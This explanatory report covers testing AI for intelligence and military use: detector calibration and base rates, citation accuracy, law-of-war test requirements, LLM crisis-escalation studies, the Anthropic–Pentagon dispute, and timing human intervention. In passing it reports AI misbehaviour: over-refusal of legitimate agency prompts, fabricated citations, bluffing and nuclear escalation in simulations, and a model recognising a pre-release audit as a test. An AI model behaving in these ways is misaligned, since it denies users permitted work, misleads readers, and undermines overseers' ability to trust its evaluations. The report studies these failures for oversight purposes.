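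Analysts must also distinguish information from assumptions and judgments. McMahon gives the example of a surveillance report that a suspected spy drove through stop lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street. Writing only that the suspect drove "evasively" replaces these facts with an interpretation. He wants AI tools to quote sources exactly, cite them, and give the grounds for any interpretation they add. In the launcher case, changing "the detector flagged this tile" to "the detector found a launcher" turns information into a judgment.

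The fourth demand is to assess plausible alternatives. A language model can list several in seconds, but McMahon would also require it to explain why each is weaker than the main judgment. For example, the vehicle in the clearing might be a logging lorry or a decoy. An assessment should include what evidence would point to each, such as stacks of timber in the next image for the lorry.

Another standard, on explaining changes from earlier assessments, is harder to meet when the software has also changed. If a retrained detector flags three more launchers than last month, the enemy may have moved more in, or the new version may mistake more lorries for launchers. The analyst needs to run both versions on the same images before reporting a build-up.

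This sentence breaks most of these rules:

> AI analysis confirms with 99% confidence that a missile launcher is hiding in the forest.

It presents a judgment as a fact, gives a detector's score as if it were the agency's confidence, and doesn't identify any source. This one is acceptable:

> Based on one satellite image and one intercepted radio message, we assess that the vehicle in the clearing is likely a mobile missile launcher.

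The sentences after it should say that confidence is low because the evidence is limited, explain the detector's role, and address the lorry and the decoy.

McMahon, a senior US government analyst, would amend the directive to require anyone using generative AI to rely on their independent judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. Analysts could comply with that, because it concerns their judgment rather than the network's calculation. Elsewhere he says analysts also need to be able to explain how a tool achieved its results, which nobody can fully do for today's neural networks. Requiring a measured error rate would be more practical.

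### Calibration and base rates

A detector's score is calibrated if it matches how often the detector is right. Among all the tiles that score 0.8, 80% should contain launchers, and the same should hold for every other score:

P(launcher | score = s) = s

Training doesn't guarantee that a detector's scores match how often it is right. To check this, testers group labelled tiles by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its tiles that contain launchers. If 200 tiles score about 0.9 and only 120 contain launchers, the detector is right 60% of the time in that range, so it is overconfident. Testers can then adjust the scores to fit the observed rates. Calibration alone isn't enough to make a detector useful. If one tile in 500 contains a launcher, a program that gives every tile a score of 0.002 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish tiles that contain launchers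 from those that don't.

Even a calibrated score can be badly wrong in use, because launchers are much rarer in a real forest than in most test sets. Suppose the agency searches 10,000 tiles, 20 of which contain launchers. The detector finds 95% of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other tiles.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| No launcher | about 100 | about 9,880 | 9,980 |
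| Total | about 119 | about 9,881 | 10,000 |

Of the 119 flags, 19 are correct, or about 16%, so in the directive's terms a flagged tile is "very unlikely" to contain a launcher. A flag on its own is therefore poor evidence for a strike, but the detector is still very useful for searching, because an analyst can look at 119 tiles instead of 10,000 and miss only one launcher.

The detector also classifies about 9,900 of the 10,000 tiles correctly, so it is 99% accurate in the ordinary sense. But a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.8% accurate. An agency buying a detector should therefore ask what share of its flags will be right where the agency plans to use it. That share depends on the base rate, meaning how common launchers are there. With 200 launchers among the 10,000 tiles, about 66% of the same detector's flags would be right.

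Odds make the calculation easier to extend. Before the search, the odds that a given tile contains a launcher are 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. A flag is 95 times as probable on a tile with a launcher as on one without, so it raises the odds to 95 to 499, the same 16%. The score of 0.99 behind the bad sentence needs a similar correction. If half the tiles in the test set contained launchers and the detector was perfectly calibrated on them, a score of 0.99 meant odds of 99 to 1 there, but only 99 to 499, or about 17%, in the forest.

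The intercepted message justifies the word "likely". If such a message is ten times as probable when a launcher is present, the odds rise to 990 to 499, or about 66%. This calculation holds only if the two sources don't share errors. Running the detector on a second image of the clearing would add much less, because anything that caused a false detection in the first image, such as a freshly cleared track, would probably still be there.

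When a language model writes "likely," the probability it has computed is that "likely" is the next word, rather than the probability that the judgment is true. An agency can test whether the word is calibrated by collecting a few hundred of the model's "likely" judgments on questions with known answers and checking whether between 55% and 80% were true. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) describes work on systems that quantify a model's uncertainty and present it to analysts. Those figures need the same check before anyone relies on them.

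### Whether citations support the claims

Retrieval is a technical answer to McMahon's demand for citations. A program searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer that cites them. In many systems the model produces the references the same way as the rest of the text, so it can invent a reference. It can also cite a real document that doesn't support the sentence.

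Language models used to invent citations very often. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) cites an early study in which 55% of the citations from GPT-3.5 and 18% from GPT-4 were entirely fabricated, often with real authors' names attached to titles that didn't exist. Access to search has reduced the problem. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked web addresses cited by ten systems from 2024 and 2025. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses didn't load and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed, although some may have been real pages that the archive missed.

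Deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report, invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. Most of that gap comes from one Google product, which invented 13.3%, while OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%.

Invented sources are fairly easy to catch. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that tests whether a web address works, and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two. A smaller model kept proposing addresses that the program had already rejected. The check would be simpler in a classified archive, where a program can look up every report number in a catalogue.

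It is much harder to establish that a real source supports the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write cited answers to research questions, fetched the cited pages, and used a language model to judge them. These are the results for four of the strongest:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
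| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |

The pages that AI models cite are nearly always on the right subject, even when they don't contain the claim, so an analyst who checks only the subject will rarely notice that a claim is unsupported. More searching made unsupported claims more common. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

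The true rates are probably somewhat better than these. The method treats a reference at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it, so a good source can be scored as a failure for a sentence it was never meant to support. Suppliers have since released newer models, so an agency should measure the version it intends to use.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined where errors enter the reports of three open-source research systems. In these systems, several agents search and take notes, then pass them to an orchestrator agent, which assembles the final report. In the best system, Nvidia's AI-Q, the cited sources supported 58.7% of the claims that needed a citation. The figures for the other two were 28.5% and 7.1%. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were claims that the responsible agent's own material didn't support.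 The rest were missing or incomplete citations, which are less serious but still leave a reader unable to check the claims.

In AI-Q, extracts from a single document were faulty only 3.8% of the time, while notes that combined several documents had errors in 70.8% of the sentences sampled. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator the extracts instead of the notes, the share of supported claims rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on 50 questions, though a difference that small could be due to chance. The comparison of extracts and notes is stronger evidence, and suggests that a drafting model should work from the original intelligence reports rather than other models' summaries. Even then, an analyst has to open the source behind each key judgment and find the passage that supports it.

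### How British officials received AI-enriched intelligence

The best public evidence on what senior readers do with such material comes from *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The institute carried it out for GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence from all sources for the government. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and officials. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials faced an invented election-security crisis and fictitious results from a machine-learning classifier.

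The officials examined the AI-enriched intelligence much more closely than they normally would other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration from evidence that people could interpret. Their technical knowledge varied so much that the better informed led the discussion and others dropped out of parts of it. One participant admitted, "I know so little about AI".

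They trusted AI more to identify events than to determine causes, and thought its results could justify starting an investigation but not, on their own, high-stakes action. The base-rate calculation supports this caution about high-stakes action. It also suggests that how much they trust AI to identify events should depend on how rare the events are.

Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations:

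- standard wording for AI's limitations, and guidance on when an assessment should mention that AI was used
- assessments that non-technical readers can follow, with technical detail available on request
- a review of what training analysts need
- basic training for decision-makers and their staff
- short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes decisions that rest on AI
- a formal accreditation programme for AI systems, with each organisation testing a system for its own specific use

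Participants generally agreed that most final assessments only need a statement that AI was used, because the analyst has already taken its error rates into account. Readers learn little from this, since the same statement would apply to a machine translation and to a detector whose flags are usually wrong. When a judgment depends on the detector, a sentence on how often its flags are right would be more useful.

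Hughes and colleagues also propose that analysts reduce a model's technical measurements to its accuracy and past consistency, then combine those two into a single rating of statistical confidence. This rating could hide the base-rate problem, because the launcher detector is both accurate and consistent and so could score well. Analysts should keep the share of flags that are correct as a separate figure.

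The study had no comparison group that received the same intelligence without the AI label, so it can't show how much of the officials' caution was due to AI. The officials also knew that researchers were watching. Hughes and colleagues expected decision-makers to ask for less assurance as they got used to AI, and that may already have happened. In other settings, reviewers have trusted AI too much.

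### Whether AI will improve analysis

The sceptical view is that faster tools weaken judgment even when their output is correct. In *Judgment Under tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst in US naval intelligence, argues that digital platforms reward speed and easily read products, which gradually makes it harder for analysts to understand a subject deeply or to hold back when the evidence is thin. Edmondson says these pressures rarely show up as immediate errors. If so, an agency could measure the accuracy of its drafts every month and still not notice the damage.

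Optimists about AI in intelligence work point first to the amount of material that nobody reads. Hughes and colleagues argue that an agency that refuses useful AI tools may breach its duty to cover the available sources, and could miss a warning as a result. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, goes further and says that agencies risk becoming obsolete unless they change. Defense One reports that the CIA plans to have its AI "coworkers" compare drafts with tradecraft standards, and Semafor reports that the agency's deputy director expects them in all of its analytic platforms within two years. A model should be good at spotting a sentence that mixes confidence with likelihood, but research on citations gives less reason to rely on it to notice when a source doesn't support a claim.

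A finished assessment leaves out most of the analyst's work, including the alternatives considered and the biases weighed in each source. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes that AI tools record those steps as the analyst works, producing a log that others can search and audit. This would help meet several of the directive's requirements. It would also let Edmondson's critics and supporters measure, for example, how many sources analysts opened before and after a new tool arrived.

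Some parts of such a log would be more reliable than others. Software can record exactly which documents an analyst opened, which version of the detector ran and the text of the model's first draft. But a model's explanation of why it ranked one hypothesis above another may not give the real reason, so an inspector should treat it as a claim to check.

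## Testing conduct against law and ethical standards

An accurate, well-sourced assessment can still lead to an unlawful strike, for example if the target is a launcher beside a clinic or its crew has already surrendered. Alignment with law and ethical standards therefore needs separate tests. These are harder to write than tests of a detector's accuracy because those standards rarely include a number to test against.

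### From a legal rule to a pass mark

The principle of distinction, a basic rule of the law of war, allows armed forces to attack fighters and military objectives but not civilians who are taking no part in the fighting, or civilian objects. To test a system against it, a team first writes a requirement for one system and one use. It then designs scenarios that might make the system break the requirement, and sets a pass mark, which is the worst result it will accept. These are invented examples for the loitering munition that carries the launcher detector:

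| Legal rule | Requirement | Scenario | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only vehicles identified as launchers | Logging lorries, buses and fire engines use the forest roads | Attacks fewer than 1 in 10,000 civilian vehicles |
| Protection of people who surrender | Break off when the crew surrenders | The crew walks away with raised hands | Breaks off in every trial |
| Precautions in attack | Break off if civilians enter the area | A bus arrives after launch | Breaks off in time in 99.9% of trials |
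| Proportionality | Stay within the commander's limit on expected civilian deaths | The launcher parks beside an occupied clinic | Never exceeds the limit |

Each requirement is narrower than the rule behind it. A munition that can't see raised hands from two kilometres away will fail the surrender test however well its designers understood the law. A munition that passes has met four requirements in the scenarios someone thought of. (How many trials it takes to support a figure such as 1 in 10,000 is a statistical question.)

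Proportionality is the hardest rule to turn into a test. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Testers can compare a system's casualty estimates with known outcomes, but no measurement can establish whether five civilian deaths are excessive for destroying one launcher. A commander has to set the limit, and testers can check only whether the system stays within it.

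Even the threshold for identifying a target contains a moral judgment. Let p be the probability that a vehicle is a launcher, B the harm of letting a launcher escape and C the harm of destroying a civilian vehicle. Holding fire has an expected cost of pB, and attacking has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Attacking has the lower cost only if

p > C / (B + C)

If destroying a civilian vehicle is as bad as missing a launcher, the threshold is 0.5. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 0.95. After the flag and the intercepted message, the vehicle in the forest clearing had a probability of about 0.66 of being a launcher, which is above the first threshold and well below the second. An engineer who keeps the software's default of 0.5 is therefore treating a lorry driver's death as no worse than a missed launcher.

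This formula is not a legal test. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The treaty doesn't specify how much doubt is enough to require this, so someone still has to choose the number and should have to defend it.

### The legal review of new weapons

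Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain has ratified the treaty. The United States hasn't, but it reviews weapons as a matter of policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review before fielding.

Government lawyers usually begin by asking whether a treaty bans the weapon, as one does for lasers designed to blind. They then ask whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, and whether forces can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects. They may approve it, with or without restrictions, or reject it. Article 36 doesn't prescribe a procedure, and states rarely publish the results.

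Lawyers reviewing a rifle can leave it to the soldier to distinguish military targets from civilian ones. An autonomous munition's software does part of that work, so they need evidence of how well it performs. This includes error rates for each kind of terrain and target, and testers who can explain what those rates leave out. A munition that is lawful over an empty desert may be unlawful near a town, so an approval should state the conditions it covers.

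Learning in the field would also make it unclear what the lawyers had approved, because the network would gradually change after their review. The simplest remedy is to freeze the parameters before the review and repeat the review after any retraining that could affect the choice of targets.

Article 36 covers weapons and the means and methods of warfare. It is doubtful whether an office detector that flags tiles for an analyst counts as any of these, even if a strike depends on it, though some lawyers read "means or method" broadly enough to include such tools. An agency can carry out the same review voluntarily without waiting for lawyers to agree. A favourable review, whether required or voluntary, doesn't make any particular attack lawful, and the commander still has to judge that at the time.

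### Building in ethical limits

Developers can write limits as rules or teach them through examples. In a rule-based design, a program checks each proposed action against a list of constraints before allowing it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" of this kind for armed robots in the late 2000s. Testers can read the rules and see which one blocked an attack.

A system can apply a rule only to what it has recognised. A rule against attacking ambulances doesn't protect an ambulance that the detector has classified as a lorry. Rules also miss cases their drafters didn't foresee, and they can conflict. If a launcher beside a clinic is about to fire on friendly troops, a rule to protect the troops and a rule to hold fire near clinics require opposite actions.

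In an example-based design, developers train a model on situations paired with judgments that people have approved. Commercial language models get much of their restraint this way. The method handles unlisted situations better, but nobody can read what the model has learned, and the model may repeat mistakes in its training examples. If every clinic in those examples had a red cross on its roof, the model may fail to recognize a clinic without one.

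Training can also make a model too cautious. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 because the agency was using the general commercial version. A test set therefore needs legitimate requests that resemble forbidden ones, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly on a test containing only forbidden requests.

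According to the same order, commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has only a monitor that records risk scores. Anthropic can't see these scores, and they don't affect the model's behaviour. An agency's testers would need to know about these differences because test results for the commercial version may not hold for the government one.

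### DARPA's two ethics programmes

DARPA's ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) aims to measure quantitatively how ethically difficult a military use of autonomy is and how ready a given system is to handle it. When it announced seven contracts, DARPA (2024) said the contractors, including Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales, would build software that generates many variations of a scenario at increasing levels of difficulty, and would try out several ethical theories. The programme doesn't build weapons or design algorithms for them.

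In the launcher case, an easy scenario might have the vehicle alone in a desert. A harder one might put it on a busy road, and a very hard one beside a clinic while its crew carries in wounded civilians. The benchmark would show at what level of difficulty the munition began to make mistakes. Two officers can agree that the clinic case is very hard and still disagree about what the munition should do, so ranking the scenarios may be easier than defining the correct conduct in each.

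ASIMOV treats adherence to the commander's intent as a key part of military values. Intent is easier to test than ethics, because a tester can ask the commander. But a system that follows its commander's intent perfectly will do so even when that intent is unlawful, so a benchmark needs to score intent and ethics separately.

Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, compares the planned scale with Technology Readiness Levels, which Browne and Bailey consider inadequate for AI. He says the programme lasts 24 months, so it should end around the turn of 2027. DARPA has promised public tools, but its announcement contains no test results. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, called the work "wildly aspirational" and admitted that nobody knew whether it was possible.

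DARPA's In the Moment programme, which began in 2022, deals with decisions on which experts disagree. Its main example is battlefield triage, where a medic must choose whom to treat first. Researchers measure attributes of human decision-makers, such as their willingness to take risks, and build algorithms that match a chosen profile. They then test whether people are more willing to delegate to an algorithm that decides as they would.

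In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), an early result from this work, Hu and colleagues wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness and moral desert, the idea that people's conduct affects what they are owed. They found that prompts could move open models such as Llama 2 and Mistral towards a chosen attribute. This is useful if an agency knows which profile it wants, but it doesn't help the agency choose between a medic who saves the most lives and one who treats the worst injured first. People may also happily delegate to an algorithm that shares their faults.

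### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers put language models in charge of invented countries and measure how far they escalate. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had copies of a single model run eight nations, each choosing from a list of actions over 14 simulated days. The five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario shifted the models' choices.

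Such findings have continued with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

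The models bluffed without being told to. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and strategic nuclear attacks occurred, but rarely. No model chose to concede or withdraw, though some reduced the level of violence. Deadlines had a large effect that tests using only open-ended scenarios would have missed. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline. Payne describes one model that seemed passive until a deadline threatened it with defeat, when it proved willing to use strategic nuclear weapons.

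In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) traded realism for experimental control. They wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the wording and the country the model was advising. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, choosing from fixed options shown in random order, which produced about 380,000 responses.

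In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was an option raised the share of nuclear recommendations for three of them, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM.

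The models often contradicted themselves when asked the same question again:

| Model | Escalation prompts on which all five answers agreed | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
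| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Part of this variation comes from the settings, which made the models sample words with some randomness. An agency could get more consistent answers by reducing the randomness, but they wouldn't necessarily be better. Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often.

Inconsistency also affects how many times an agency should test each prompt. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of its answers to a prompt, a tester who asks once has an 80% chance of missing it. Asking five times reduces that chance to 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and asking ten times reduces it to about 11%.

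The main objection to this work is that a game doesn't predict what a model would do in an agency. Payne's games all produced a winner, which may have rewarded aggression, and random accidents sometimes replaced a model's action with a more escalatory one. Jensen and colleagues concede that a single multiple-choice question is "not an approximation of use". The answer options left out consulting allies, sending private signals and asking for more information. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did in the audit before its release.

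Because of this objection, neither the 8% nor the 23% can be read as a forecast. It weakens the comparisons between models less, because every model faced the same options and they still gave different answers. The results are a good reason to distrust a single answer from any of these models in a crisis. To learn more, an agency would have to test its own system, with its own prompts and documents, and have its officers answer the same questions. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their study can't show whether the models are more warlike than the people they would advise.

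### Whose standards a test applies

Every test of conduct reflects its authors' view of good conduct. Two international relations experts wrote all the scenarios for Jensen and colleagues, who acknowledge that the pair's national and institutional background may have affected the selection. The results also show how hard it is to find a neutral standard. Across the eight models, the nuclear share was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States.

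This could be prejudice absorbed from the training data, or it could fairly reflect doctrine, because some states do threaten early nuclear use and the models sometimes cited a country's stated policy in their reasons. Jensen and colleagues decline to call it bias. The right answer depends on the model's job. A model that helps analysts predict North Korea's behaviour should imitate North Korean policy, whereas a model that advises American officials should follow American law and policy whichever country it is discussing. An agency needs to decide which job it is testing for before it can grade the answers.

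### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, a dispute over whose standards apply to AI reached the American courts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a contract clause that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

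Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. He said the limits on these uses came from knowledge of how the models fail. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

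The Pentagon held that it must decide, within the law, which functions its AI tools can safely perform. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. A Pentagon spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

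If that statement is taken at face value, the two sides disagreed little about what Claude should do in the near future. But a spokesman's statement doesn't bind the department, and Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that have passed senior review. The main disagreement was about who could rule such uses out.

The dispute then moved quickly:

- **24 February 2026:** Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.
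- **27 February:** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.
- **9 March:** Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, DC, because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes.
- **26 March:** Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction in California.
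- **8 April:** The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation during the case.
- **27 August:** Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.
- **25 September:** The Washington court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one.

Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models through a back door, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The record also contained no explanation of why the Pentagon's own tests of each new Claude model would not reveal hidden biases. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here".

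In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority considered it the secretary's job to balance the risks of a new technology. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

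The two courts applied different statutes, but they also disagreed about how much evidence the government needs before it acts on distrust. Testing can't settle that question, because no set of tests can prove that a large model contains no hidden behaviour. The Pentagon's fear was therefore not absurd. But the same limit applies to every closed model it might buy instead, so the case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether officials had good reason to trust the company less than its competitors.

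The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Lin's judgment in the California case set aside the wider ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic and the steps other agencies took to carry out the president's order. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the full court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists the government's appeal in the California case as still open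 in October.

### Who should set the limits

The main reason for leaving limits on military AI to elected officials is that voters can remove a government but not the board of a software company. A second, practical reason is that a commander who relied on five suppliers with five sets of terms might discover a restriction in the middle of an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because this makes operations uncertain.

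This argument is strong against a company that wants to approve individual missions, but weaker against one that states its limits before signing a contract, since the Pentagon can then buy from someone else, as Lin pointed out. Congress is also an elected and accountable authority, alongside the defence secretary, and could forbid or permit particular uses by statute. A statute would carry more democratic weight than a contract term or a secretary's memorandum.

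There are technical and moral arguments for letting a supplier refuse. The technical argument is that a manufacturer often knows best where its product fails. Testers could check Amodei's claim that Claude is too unreliable for autonomous killing, but they would need a requirement, scenarios and a pass mark, preferably agreed with evaluators who work for neither side. If Claude passed, that would remove the technical objection but not the moral one. Anthropic also told the court that dropping its limits would contradict the company's values, and people don't generally have to help with what they think is wrong.

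A supplier's refusal matters more when there are few suppliers. If one company out of five refuses, the government loses little, but if all five do, they are in effect making defence policy. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic warns that the Washington ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A supplier that fears such punishment may also hesitate to report that its model is unfit for a task, and the agency would then lose information it needs for its own tests.

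"All lawful uses" makes the law the only limit, but lawful conduct can still be wrong. An agency might legally buy location records, public posts and shopping data separately, then use AI to combine them into a detailed account of someone's private life. The accountability pillar of NSPM-11 bars unlawful surveillance, so it does not cover this case if no law forbids it. In war, a strike can be legally proportionate and still kill people whom a more patient commander would have spared.

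An elected government can hold AI to a stricter standard than the legal minimum, even if one accepts the usual argument that it should decide because people disagree about ethics beyond the law. Armed forces regularly adopt rules of engagement that are stricter than the law, for moral or political reasons, and they can hold an AI system to the same rules. To do so, an agency has to write the stricter rule into its tests and check the system's use against it. Claude Gov's usage policy had no such check. Anthropic could neither enforce the policy technically nor see the Pentagon's prompts, so it relied on the Pentagon to comply as promised.

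## Human monitoring and intervention

Ethical and legal limits on an AI system must be enforced while it is running, usually by a person who watches it and can stop it. NSPM-11 sets no time limit for correcting a system, so an agency has to work one out for each use.

### Stopping a system in time

Someone has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and act. The action then has to take effect. All this prevents the harm only if

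t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(effect) < t(harm)

where t(harm) is the time from the first visible sign of danger to the harm itself.

Suppose a loitering munition with the launcher detector selects a target and alerts its operator that it will strike in 60 seconds. At that moment, a bus pulls up beside the target. In one case, the operator is watching only that munition over a clear radio link. In the other, the operator is watching six munitions and the enemy is jamming the link.

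| Step | One munition, clear link | Six munitions, jammed link |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the bus | 8 s | 30 s |
| Understand that it may carry civilians | 12 s | 20 s |
| Decide to break off | 5 s | 5 s |
| Press the abort button | 2 s | 2 s |
| Munition receives the command and turns away | 3 s | 15 s |
| Total | 30 s | 72 s |
| Time to impact | 60 s | 60 s |

The first case passes with 30 seconds to spare, and the second fails by 12 seconds even though the abort button works. The agency could assign each operator fewer munitions, or make each munition circle for another minute before it dives. If it can do neither, only an automatic cut-off will be fast enough.

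Testers should look at the slowest trials, because an operator who needs 30 seconds on average to intervene may need 70 on a bad day. If nothing on the screen suggests a problem, the operator won't notice it, however much time there is.

### Approving each action or supervising

An agency can have a human in the loop, who approves each action, or a human on the loop, who watches the system act by itself and can intervene. The main difference is what happens when the person does nothing. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 strikes on launchers in a day, and ten reviewers work around the clock, each taking half an hour per strike. Together they can examine 480. If every strike needs approval, the other 520 have to wait, and some launchers may fire or escape in the meantime. With a human on the loop, those 520 go ahead unexamined.

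A person who approves strikes needs to see the evidence as well as the system's conclusion. When the system flags a possible launcher, the person needs the original image and its date, evidence from a source that the same software did not process, a description of what is nearby, and a measure of how often such flags are right on similar terrain. The person must also be able to reject the target or ask for another image, and rejecting it should take no more effort than approving it.

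*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 strike in Syria during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor said he and the two friends killed in the attack were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. The commander needed to know who was in the vehicle, but a detector can establish only that a vehicle is on the road.

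A supervisor has less time for each action and needs different information: what the system is doing, what it will do next, how long remains before that next action becomes irreversible, and whether the link is working. The controls must let the supervisor stop one action or all of them. The supervisor also has to know in advance what the system will do if the link fails.

### Trusting a system too much or too little

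Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice when it should be followed. Either error can be fatal. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

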